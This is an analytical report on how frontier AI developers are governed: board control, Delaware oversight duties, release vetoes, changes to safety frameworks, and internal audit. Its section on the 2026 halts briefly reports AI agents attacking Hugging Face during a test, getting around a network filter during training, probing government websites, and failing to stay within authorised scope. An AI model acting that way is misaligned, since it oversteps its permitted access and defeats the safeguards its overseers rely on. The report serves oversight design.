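| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | Zuckerberg decides |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with power concentrated in Elon Musk | Musk decides |

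Meta's board can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can then vote out the directors who did it. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, has been in a similar position since its share offering, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes as having concentrated power with Musk. A head of safety at either company should assume that a direct line to the board gives no protection against a determined chief executive. A direct line can still help when the chief executive is misinformed, or when the problem lies with a manager below him. Alphabet's directors can dismiss Pichai as long as Page and Brin, who both sit on the board, agree.

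**OpenAI.** In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business, but it appoints and removes every director, as a memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed. It would appoint the whole board even if it owned 5%. A scholar of nonprofits therefore confused owning shares with choosing directors when he or she argued in The Conversation in February 2026 that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

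His other objection, that the two boards overlap, is stronger. When he wrote, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so the Foundation directors who could replace the business's directors were nearly all the same people. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. By then, D'Angelo was the only outside director who had served since before Altman became chief executive. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, and he can attend the business's board meetings but not vote at them. Kolter and Christiano add expertise and have less reason to defend the business's decisions. But two directors cannot outvote the rest of the board, so a useful test is how many of the Foundation's directors would have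 to vote against their own earlier decisions to remove Altman.

**Anthropic.** The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors. The trust could originally elect one of five directors, and its share was due to rise to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees cannot themselves dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to act through the directors they elect.

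The other three seats depend on the founders. Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, and Founder LLC holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Amodei and six other founders each have one vote on how those votes are cast, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can therefore outvote all the public shareholders together. This spreads power more widely than at Meta, since Amodei needs three allies. But the seven have worked together for years, and one is his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair.

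She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but the trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. So the trust's power, which exists to check management, also lets a senior manager help choose directors. Members of the audit committee must still be independent.

If the three directors elected by the founders back Amodei, all four of the trust's directors must vote to dismiss him, which is the 41% case in the earlier calculation. However, he cannot vote those four out afterwards. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and noted that the founders helped to select the first ones. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch, reports that an older charter let large majorities of shareholders change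 the trust without the trustees' consent. Anyone checking the trust today should look for the equivalent clause in the current charter and work out how many of the required votes the founders hold.

After OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's trust makes it harder to replace the directors after such a crisis. But like OpenAI's staff, Anthropic's staff own shares and could find jobs elsewhere within a day, and no charter can stop them from leaving.

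In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls on each company to designate an independent board committee to oversee safety controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 3 December the White House said the companies would aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The statement did not name the committees, but OpenAI's safety and security committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee are obvious candidates, since both existed before officials met the companies in December.

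At Meta and SpaceX, even a committee made up entirely of directors with no ties to the company would serve only as long as the controlling shareholder wants. Those companies could make the committee more useful by promising that a member who leaves early may publish the reasons. Zuckerberg or Musk could still remove members, but it would be much harder to do so quietly.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

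OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to want information about safety. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders can sue directors who fail in either duty.

The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which Delaware's Supreme Court decided in 2019. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder who had obtained the board's records alleged that no committee was responsible for food safety, that the directors had no regular time to discuss it, and that no rule required managers to tell them about it. Managers had received a series of bad test results,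 but the minutes did not show that they had told the board.

The directors replied that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court held that this was not enough. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to assume the shareholder's facts were true. The parties later settled.

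The judges also had to decide whether enough of the directors were independent of the chief executive, Paul Kruse, to be trusted to decide whether to sue him. The lower court had accepted one director, a retired finance chief, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on whether the same person should be both chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed because the director owed his career to Kruse's family, which had also led a fundraising effort that put the director's name on a college building. The judges thought that someone could vote against a friend on governance and still be unable to sue him. An AI developer's directors may likewise be unable to dismiss a chief executive whom they question sharply every quarter.

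An AI developer whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would look a lot like Blue Bell. In 2021 a lower Delaware court let a similar claim go ahead against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. But directors are liable only for bad faith, so a poor reporting system that they honestly thought adequate will usually protect them. A quarterly safety summary edited by the chief executive's staff might well be enough to satisfy their duty.

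Delaware courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turn out badly, as opposed to breaches of the law. Releasing a dangerous model could count as a business risk if no law forbids it. The duty applies more clearly where a statute requires a developer to test its models or follow its own safety framework, because the directors then have a legal obligation to monitor.

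Only shareholders can bring such a suit, and any damages normally go to the company, so people harmed by a model get nothing from it. This is also true at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider those people's interests but owe them no duty they could enforce in court. The suits usually come after the damage, and they don't give extra votes to a director who wants to act beforehand. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the directors responsible for xAI are subject to Texas law instead.

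## Deciding who can stop a training run or a release

A board that can dismiss its chief executive will rarely want to do so over one launch, so someone needs a narrower power to stop the launch. Suppose the head of safety at an AI developer objects to a model's release two days before the planned date, because the filter meant to block requests for help with dangerous pathogens failed against 6 of 100 new attempts to get around it. The chief executive disagrees. He points out that earlier tests put the failure rate at 1 in 100 and says engineers can improve the filter after the launch.

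The outcome depends on whether the head of safety has the power to advise, delay, veto or approve.

| Her power | Who decides about Thursday | What the company records | When the directors learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The chief executive | Her recommendation, and his reasons if the rules require them | Perhaps at the next quarterly meeting |
| Delay | She can postpone the launch for a fixed period, then he decides | A dated notice with her evidence | On Tuesday, if the notice goes to them automatically |
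| Veto | She does, unless a board committee overrules her | Her objection and any vote to overrule it | When he appeals to them |
| Approve | She does, because the model cannot launch without her signature | A signed statement of what she checked | When he appeals, or when they read the statement |

If the filter's true failure rate were one in 100, a test of 100 attempts would produce six or more failures only about once in 2,000 times, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The new attempts are probably harder than the old ones, and a week's delay would be useful because evaluators could find out whether real attackers would think of them. But the delay would not stop a chief executive who has already made up his mind, since he can wait a week.

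If the head of safety can veto a training run or release, the chief executive has to go to the board and explain why it should overrule her. If she can only advise, she has to go over his head to reach the directors, which few employees do lightly.

A veto and an approval rule have different results when the person who holds the power does nothing. If she is on leave, or the test results arrive late, a launch goes ahead under a veto but waits under an approval rule. An approval rule therefore requires the people who want to launch to show that the model is safe enough. It also requires a deputy who can sign, and it becomes worthless if signing turns into a habit.

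The same powers can apply to training. Engineers can usually save a copy of a half-trained model and resume later, so stopping a run is easier to undo than a release. But a run has no public launch date, so outsiders will not notice if someone ignores an objection. Whoever holds the power also needs a way to use it at any hour, such as an engineer on call with permission to shut down the run.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

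The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows that advice can achieve little when safety staff depend on the programme they advise. During its launch in January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers obtained none. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were meant to check it, and that those staff could do little analysis of their own. They attended the meetings about the foam strike but were "present but passive". Managers also required engineers to show that the shuttle was in danger, instead of the usual requirement to show that it was safe, and the engineers needed pictures of the shuttle that had not been taken to do that.

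The investigators proposed an independent technical authority, funded by NASA's headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. It would set the technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Programme managers would still run the programme but could no longer relax a requirement to meet a launch date.

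NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to individual engineers. In 2006 it moved the authority into the engineering and safety organisations of its field centres, outside the programmes' chain of command. Disputes could go up to the head of the agency, who made the final decision.

That June the chief engineer and the head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the shuttle Discovery's next launch, because foam might still break off. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight does not show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. The process was much better than in 2003, because two senior people put their objections on record before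 the launch and a named person accepted the risk.

An AI developer would find NASA's arrangement harder to run because NASA had decades of written requirements for physical parts, while AI evaluators are still working out which test results count as safe.

### The rules at three developers

The three developers' published rules differ in how much detail they give about who decides. In the table, "residual risk" means the risk left after safeguards, and "marginal risk" means the risk a model adds to the existing risk from other companies' models.

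| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the Risk Report | Staff who assess residual risk |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate | Management, in most cases | Launch Review forum |
| Who can formally overrule | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the Risk Report relies on marginal risk | Not stated in the framework |
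| Who must be told | Safety and Security Committee | The trust, in regular briefings | Not stated for individual releases |
| Who can change the framework | No final approver named; the committee sees material changes | The board, under the rules before February 2026 | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff, whom the company did not name when it published the current rules in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group assesses residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, and lets the board reverse a decision.

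In the invented case, the Safety Advisory Group would therefore only advise. Altman could reject its advice on Tuesday evening, and the launch would go ahead unless the committee heard about it and acted within two days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, bars deployment when residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. That rule doesn't settle a dispute between the head of safety and the chief executive over whether a risk is acceptable. A more useful rule requires OpenAI to document why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. The head of safety could insist on a specific condition, such as a failure rate above 2%, which would make the next bad result harder to explain away.

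Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers and its reasons for going ahead. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve the report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Managers therefore need approval from both if they argue that rival models already give the same help with pathogens, but not if they argue that the filter is good enough. Requiring approval for the first argument is sensible, because every developer in a race can use it. But a manager who wants to avoid a vote has a reason to overstate how well the filter works. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board to sign off on any model above a certain capability level.

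**Google DeepMind.** Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bars the release of a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk, but it does not identify that function. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) assigns approval of model releases to a Launch Review forum. A council of Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors makes recommendations on long-term questions about advanced AI. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects. Its chairs are the chief operating officer and a vice-president, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

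An employee who objected to a launch would struggle to work out from these documents who could stop it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, criticizes the framework's one-paragraph governance section for the same reason. Google DeepMind may have clear internal rules, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them. Its framework also allows the argument from marginal risk without the extra approval that Anthropic requires.

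The rules for training are weaker than those for release. At Google DeepMind, inadequate safeguards against misuse by customers can block an outside release but not further development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches "Critical", the company's highest danger level.

### Who can rewrite the rules

Until February 2026, an Anthropic employee who objected to a launch could cite the company's public promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise. It kept the safeguards already in place but turned some stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

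Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards in a way that was easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

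Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A promise to pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

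Many people had taken the promise as binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees telling him to hold the company to the promise. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. For a head of safety, that freedom is much weaker than an obligation. She may have the same title, salary and access to the board, but she can no longer point to a rule that the launch would break.

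The old rules required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so board control does not guarantee that a commitment will survive. The directors may agree with management, perhaps for good reasons. Later amendments can also strengthen oversight. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

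Small changes deserve attention too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand. It activated that level the same month. The original wording may have been unrealistic, but a company that narrows a requirement just before it has to meet it should expect its directors to ask why.

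A safety committee could let management tighten the framework at any time but require the committee's approval to loosen it. A looser rule should not apply to a model already in final testing, because the chief executive could then win a dispute over that model by changing the rule. The committee should also publish the change before it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days after making them, by which time a model could already have launched.

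### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed a safety committee in May 2024, soon after disbanding the Superalignment team. Observer reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The other five members were senior employees. Two of them had resigned when the old board dismissed Altman in 2023, and the other three had signed the letter demanding his return. The committee could only advise the board, and the directors received its advice on the company's safety from a group that Altman led.

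Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee that summer while Altman was still a member, as OpenAI announced at the time. Altman left in September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The committee became independent, with Kolter as chair alongside D'Angelo, Seligman and retired general Paul Nakasone. According to Peters in The Verge, executives would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a launch.

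The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 went further by giving the committee authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee could therefore stop Thursday's launch even if Altman were right that the filter met the written standard. The power to halt is explicit for releases but less clear for training runs.

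The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. On 9 September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, its new director, would also join the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the American government. The announcement confirms that Kolter is still chair and describes the committee's role as governing safety and security practices across OpenAI. It does not mention the committee's power over releases.

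Christiano set out his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). His subjective estimate of the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI is 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He adds that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

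Christiano has disagreed with the company in public, so people would notice if he resigned in protest. But the committee depends on staff to run tests and report the results. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Kolter and Christiano now need to know which of those groups would tell them if a model failed a test two days before launch.

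### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times in 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking |
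| 18 August (announced) | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | It was strengthening safeguards |
| By 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had got around a network filter during training |
| 28 September (reported) | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

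The dates and reasons come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and reports by Reuters, the Press Trust of India and The Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August, so the decision rules above may change.

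These accounts generally attribute the decisions to "OpenAI" without specifying whether Altman, other executives or the Safety and Security Committee made them. Management probably did, because the framework assigns such decisions to leadership. Anthropic likewise announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that people with the power to act saw a bad test result and took it seriously. It is much weaker evidence of independent oversight, because executives who want a halt will order one whether or not anyone could have forced them to. OpenAI's executives also had other reasons for caution by September, such as a Senate investigation and months of bad publicity.

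The committee may still have had some influence. Executives who expect a veto may cancel a launch before the committee issues one, just as auditors soften a report before anyone complains. Outsiders could tell whether the committee had this kind of influence if OpenAI published when the Safety Advisory Group made each recommendation, when the committee heard about it, and how often leadership rejected the group's advice.

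Restarts are a better test of a committee's independence than halts. When work has stopped, management usually wants to resume, so a committee that has to approve the restart may need to disagree with the chief executive. OpenAI resumed its largest training run after ten days. In September it said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but an independent committee should check whether that confidence is justified.

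### The cost of a veto

The usual objection to vetoes is that they slow work down and blur responsibility. A cautious head of safety might block safe launches. Engineers might test less carefully because they expect her to catch their mistakes, and a chief executive could blame her for missed deadlines. If a model she approved caused harm, she and the chief executive could each say the other had made the decision.

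Delay is a real problem when too many people hold a veto. If five people each independently block 5% of safe launches by mistake, together they will block about 23% of them. One person with the same error rate, at a developer with twelve launches a year, would make roughly one mistaken block every 20 months. If the committee has to uphold or overrule each block within two days, the delay does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model.

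The developer should give one person, with a named deputy, the power to stop a training run or release, and limit that power to the tests the committee has listed. Other evaluators could be allowed to delay a launch for a day or two while that person reviews their evidence. Updates that only tighten safeguards should be exempt, because blocking a filter repair would leave the public with the faulty filter.

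Responsibility stays clear if a launch needs two signatures for different things. The head of safety signs to confirm that the model passed the required tests. The chief executive signs to confirm that the company should release it, and remains responsible for the consequences. If the committee overrules the head of safety, the directors sign in her place. In the invented case, someone would then have to sign a statement on Wednesday that a filter that fails 6 times in 100 is good enough.

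## Setting up internal audit at an AI developer

A signed release form names the people responsible for a launch, but the board still needs internal auditors to check that the evaluators ran the required tests properly.

### Benefits and limits

In Schuett's view, internal auditors could find weak risk management that the people involved have reasons to overlook. Evaluators may never test for some dangerous ability, so an auditor would examine how they choose their tests and compare them with other developers' tests. Laboratory results may also fail to predict how a model behaves once the public uses it. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones to help the board decide how much to trust the tests.

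Safety frameworks need checking too, because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the framework only superficially. The directors would then know more about the company's real practices, though Schuett admits it is hard to say what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

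He also suggests that internal auditors receive complaints from whistleblowers, a less typical job for them. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. Internal auditors don't answer to the research lead and can take the engineer's concern to the board. Because they work for the company, she can also show them material that would be dangerous to give to outsiders. However, staff may become guarded in ordinary audit interviews if they know the same team collects accusations. The head of internal audit could reduce this problem by having one auditor handle complaints and keeping that person off audits of the teams concerned.

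Schuett expects some executives and researchers to find internal audit annoying, and some to oppose it. Internal audit could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. He argues that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows why a company might want to check its products, but it is little evidence of whether investors would punish a company for missing a dangerous capability.

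Senior managers can also capture internal audit informally, so Schuett wants outside auditors as well. Internal audit also needs able people, few of whom know both auditing and AI. Schuett recommends both teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI specialists to audit. A career auditor will know to ask for the original log instead of a summary, but may not notice that a test is meaningless. A former evaluator probably would notice, but may have designed the test or be friends with the person who did.

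When he wrote in 2024, the leading developers did not seem to have internal audit functions, board risk committees or chief risk officers. He relied on public information and warned that companies might keep such arrangements private or call them something else. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given board committees responsibility for safety, so his description of board committees is out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about developers' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Most outside checks covered particular model abilities or information security.

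In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would empower internal teams to check their safety controls. A promise does not show that a working team exists, so anyone assessing a developer should ask for the team's charter, its last audit plan and the name of the person who approved that plan.

### Scope, staffing, timing and access

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels.

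| Level | What auditors might check | Cost and disruption | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a filter still blocks harmful requests when people try to get around it | High | Weaknesses that let someone steal the model |
| System | Whether monitoring would catch misuse, and who can use unreleased models | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people approved a release, with the right information | Low | Safeguards that fail in practice |

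Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. An audit that covers little besides governance can miss serious failures, though a developer might be tempted to do one because governance findings last longest and cost least. An auditor who read only the procedures at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, could have given it a good report, because it had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents. But Equifax left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

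A developer can staff internal audit with its own employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees learn how the company works and can examine secrets without sending them elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive information and may go easy on a client that also buys its consulting services.

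Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. The specialists can work on a difficult model test without seeing everything else. This protects independence only if the head of internal audit or the board committee chooses the specialists. If the chief executive decides whether to renew their contract, the specialists have the same reason to be cautious as an employee whose bonus the chief executive sets.

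A new internal audit function can also move in-house as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside specialists, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

**Timing.** In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer at that pace would release about three more models before the next annual audit. Auditing everything quarterly would take up much of the safety staff's time with interviews and document requests. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing stable subjects such as governance annually, and auditing more often where a model has crossed a danger threshold or an incident has exposed a weakness.

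Auditors can also carry out a short, unplanned review in six to eight weeks, though it gives the board weaker assurance than a full audit. Revising the audit plan takes much less staff time than doing more audits, because it mostly involves the head of internal audit, so the head should review the plan with the committee at least every quarter.

Auditors need access to organisation charts and policies to learn how the company is supposed to work, and to written procedures to judge whether its controls could be effective. They need interviews and incident records to learn what staff actually do. To check a model or computer system directly, they need logs, test results and sometimes the model itself, which is the most dangerous of these materials to expose.

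Security is often a good reason to keep auditors out, which also makes it the easiest excuse for doing so. But a developer can limit the risk without refusing access. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of two of its models, with limits on time and rate. A developer could likewise have auditors work in a locked-down room and record what they open.

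If auditors still cannot see the technical evidence, they should tell the board that they can offer only "limited assurance", a formal term for a weaker conclusion based on less evidence. The committee should also receive a list of every refused access request, with the name of the person who refused it, so that a chief executive can't cite security to narrow an audit without the directors knowing.

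### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer's committee asks whether the company followed its own safety framework before releasing its latest model, and the audit takes 60 working days.

The auditor spends the first five days turning the framework into criteria that the company either met or did not. This can be hard because frameworks often contain vague words like "adequate". She agrees the meaning of such words with the committee before looking at any results, so that nobody can choose the definition that produces a pass. If the framework gives no usable standard for an important step, she reports that as a finding.

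| Criterion | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators tested the same version that the company released | Digital fingerprints of both files | Met |
| The filter let through no more than 2% of at least 500 harmful requests | Test log and repeated tests | Not met |
| Somebody who had not built the filter judged it | Staff records and interviews | Met |
| The head of safety signed before the launch | Dated release record | Met |
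| The committee received the full test results two days before the launch | Committee's document system | Not met |

She then spends 15 days on records. She copies them from the company's systems herself, because a folder prepared by the evaluations team might leave out an embarrassing test. She also works backwards from the released model, because if she started from the completed tests, she could find each one sound and never notice that a required test was missing. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, confirms that the evaluators tested the right version.

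The filter let through 8 of the 380 harmful requests that reached it, or 2.1%. The evaluators reported 8 of 500, or 1.6%, but the log shows that 120 of those requests crashed before reaching the filter, and the testing software counted them as blocked.

Interviews take another ten days. The auditor meets people separately and asks each to describe what they did on particular days, since people tend to say yes when asked whether they followed the procedure. One evaluator says she noticed the crashes and mentioned them to her manager, who thought they were harmless. An engineer says the committee received a two-page summary because the full results were late. The auditor checks both accounts against messages and file dates.

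She spends 15 days repeating tests, with help from a specialist who did not work on the release. They rerun the 120 crashed attempts on a saved copy of the released model with its original filter, and 4 get through. The corrected result is 12 out of 500, or 2.4%.

Grading the findings takes five days. The committee has already approved the scale, under which a finding is "high" if it could have changed a release decision. The auditor grades the filter result "high" and the missing committee papers "medium". The head of evaluations objects that 2.4% is hardly different from 2%, since a filter with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would let through 12 or more of 500 requests about 30% of the time.

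His statistics are right, and the report should include them. The test does not show that the filter is worse than the framework allows. But the framework's limit applies to the measured result, and the company released a model that had not met it. If 500 attempts are too few for a 2% limit to make sense, the company should run more tests or change the rule openly. The auditor keeps the "high" grade because the people who approved the release thought the model had passed.

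The auditors spend the last ten days on the report, including three for managers to comment. They send it to the committee and management at the same time. Each finding needs a recommendation, a response from management and a named person to fix the problem by a set date. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in this form. In it, the company deleted records of conversations before investigators could use them, so the auditors recommend keeping the records of flagged sessions for longer.

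The auditor should recommend correcting the testing software and, more importantly, rechecking every earlier model the company tested with it, since those results may be wrong too. The auditor should return after the due date to see whether the corrections work, because managers can mark a problem as fixed when they have only written a plan.

### How much six auditors can cover

Each auditor has about 200 working days a year after holidays and training, so a team of six has 1,200. If the team spends a quarter of those days on planning, following up old findings and meeting the committee, 900 remain, enough for 15 audits of 60 days each.

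Suppose the developer has 24 processes worth auditing and a team that can complete 15 audits a year. Five of the processes are high-risk, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model's weights. Auditing those five twice a year takes ten audits. The team can use the remaining five audits each year for the other 19 processes, so it will need almost four years to audit them all once.

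| Auditors | Days available for audits | 60-day audits a year | Left for the nineteen other processes | Time to cover all nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 10 | 0 | Never |
| 6 | 900 | 15 | 5 | 3.8 years |
| 8 | 1,200 | 20 | 10 | 1.9 years |

If the company cut its audit team from six to four, nobody would ever audit the other nineteen processes, some of which may be riskier than the company thinks. A chief executive could still truthfully present the cut as a one-third saving that leaves every high-risk audit in place. When management proposes a budget, the committee should therefore ask which audits it would remove.

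Sixty days per audit may also be optimistic. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 80 to 100 days. At that rate, six auditors could finish only nine to eleven audits a year, all of which would go to high-risk processes. An unplanned review after an incident would displace one of those audits.

The team could audit only the two fastest-changing high-risk processes twice a year and the other three once. With 60-day audits, that takes seven of the year's fifteen audits, and the remaining eight would let the team cover the other nineteen processes in about two and a half years. This seems better than auditing all five high-risk processes twice. The committee should approve the list of high-risk processes, because a manager who wants fewer audits could otherwise argue that his process belongs among the nineteen.

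The largest developers should be able to afford an internal audit team. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so six auditors would have been roughly one for every 880 employees. Finding six people who can read an evaluation log and are willing to report findings that embarrass a colleague may be harder than paying them.

### What the accord and the EU code ask for

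The six companies made their promise about internal teams in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
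2. It must "empower an internal team" to make sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent board committee oversees the people running the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The word "independent" applies to the outside auditor and the board committee, but not to the internal team. A chief executive could appoint the team's head, set her pay and dismiss her without breaking these commitments, as long as the committee still oversaw the team and received its reports. Directors who want more control could reasonably argue that they cannot "oversee" an auditor whom somebody else can fire, but the companies did not state this explicitly.

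The team's duties are also unclear. Internal auditors normally leave repairs to managers, but under the accord the internal team has to make sure that repairs happen. A team that did the repairs would be judging its own work. A developer can avoid this by making a manager responsible for every repair and having the auditors only check it. The developer should also keep anyone who designs or runs the controls off the team.

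The accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets no detailed standards for what outside auditors must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public, might punish developers that break their promises. But it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "empower" a team, because nobody has defined the word.

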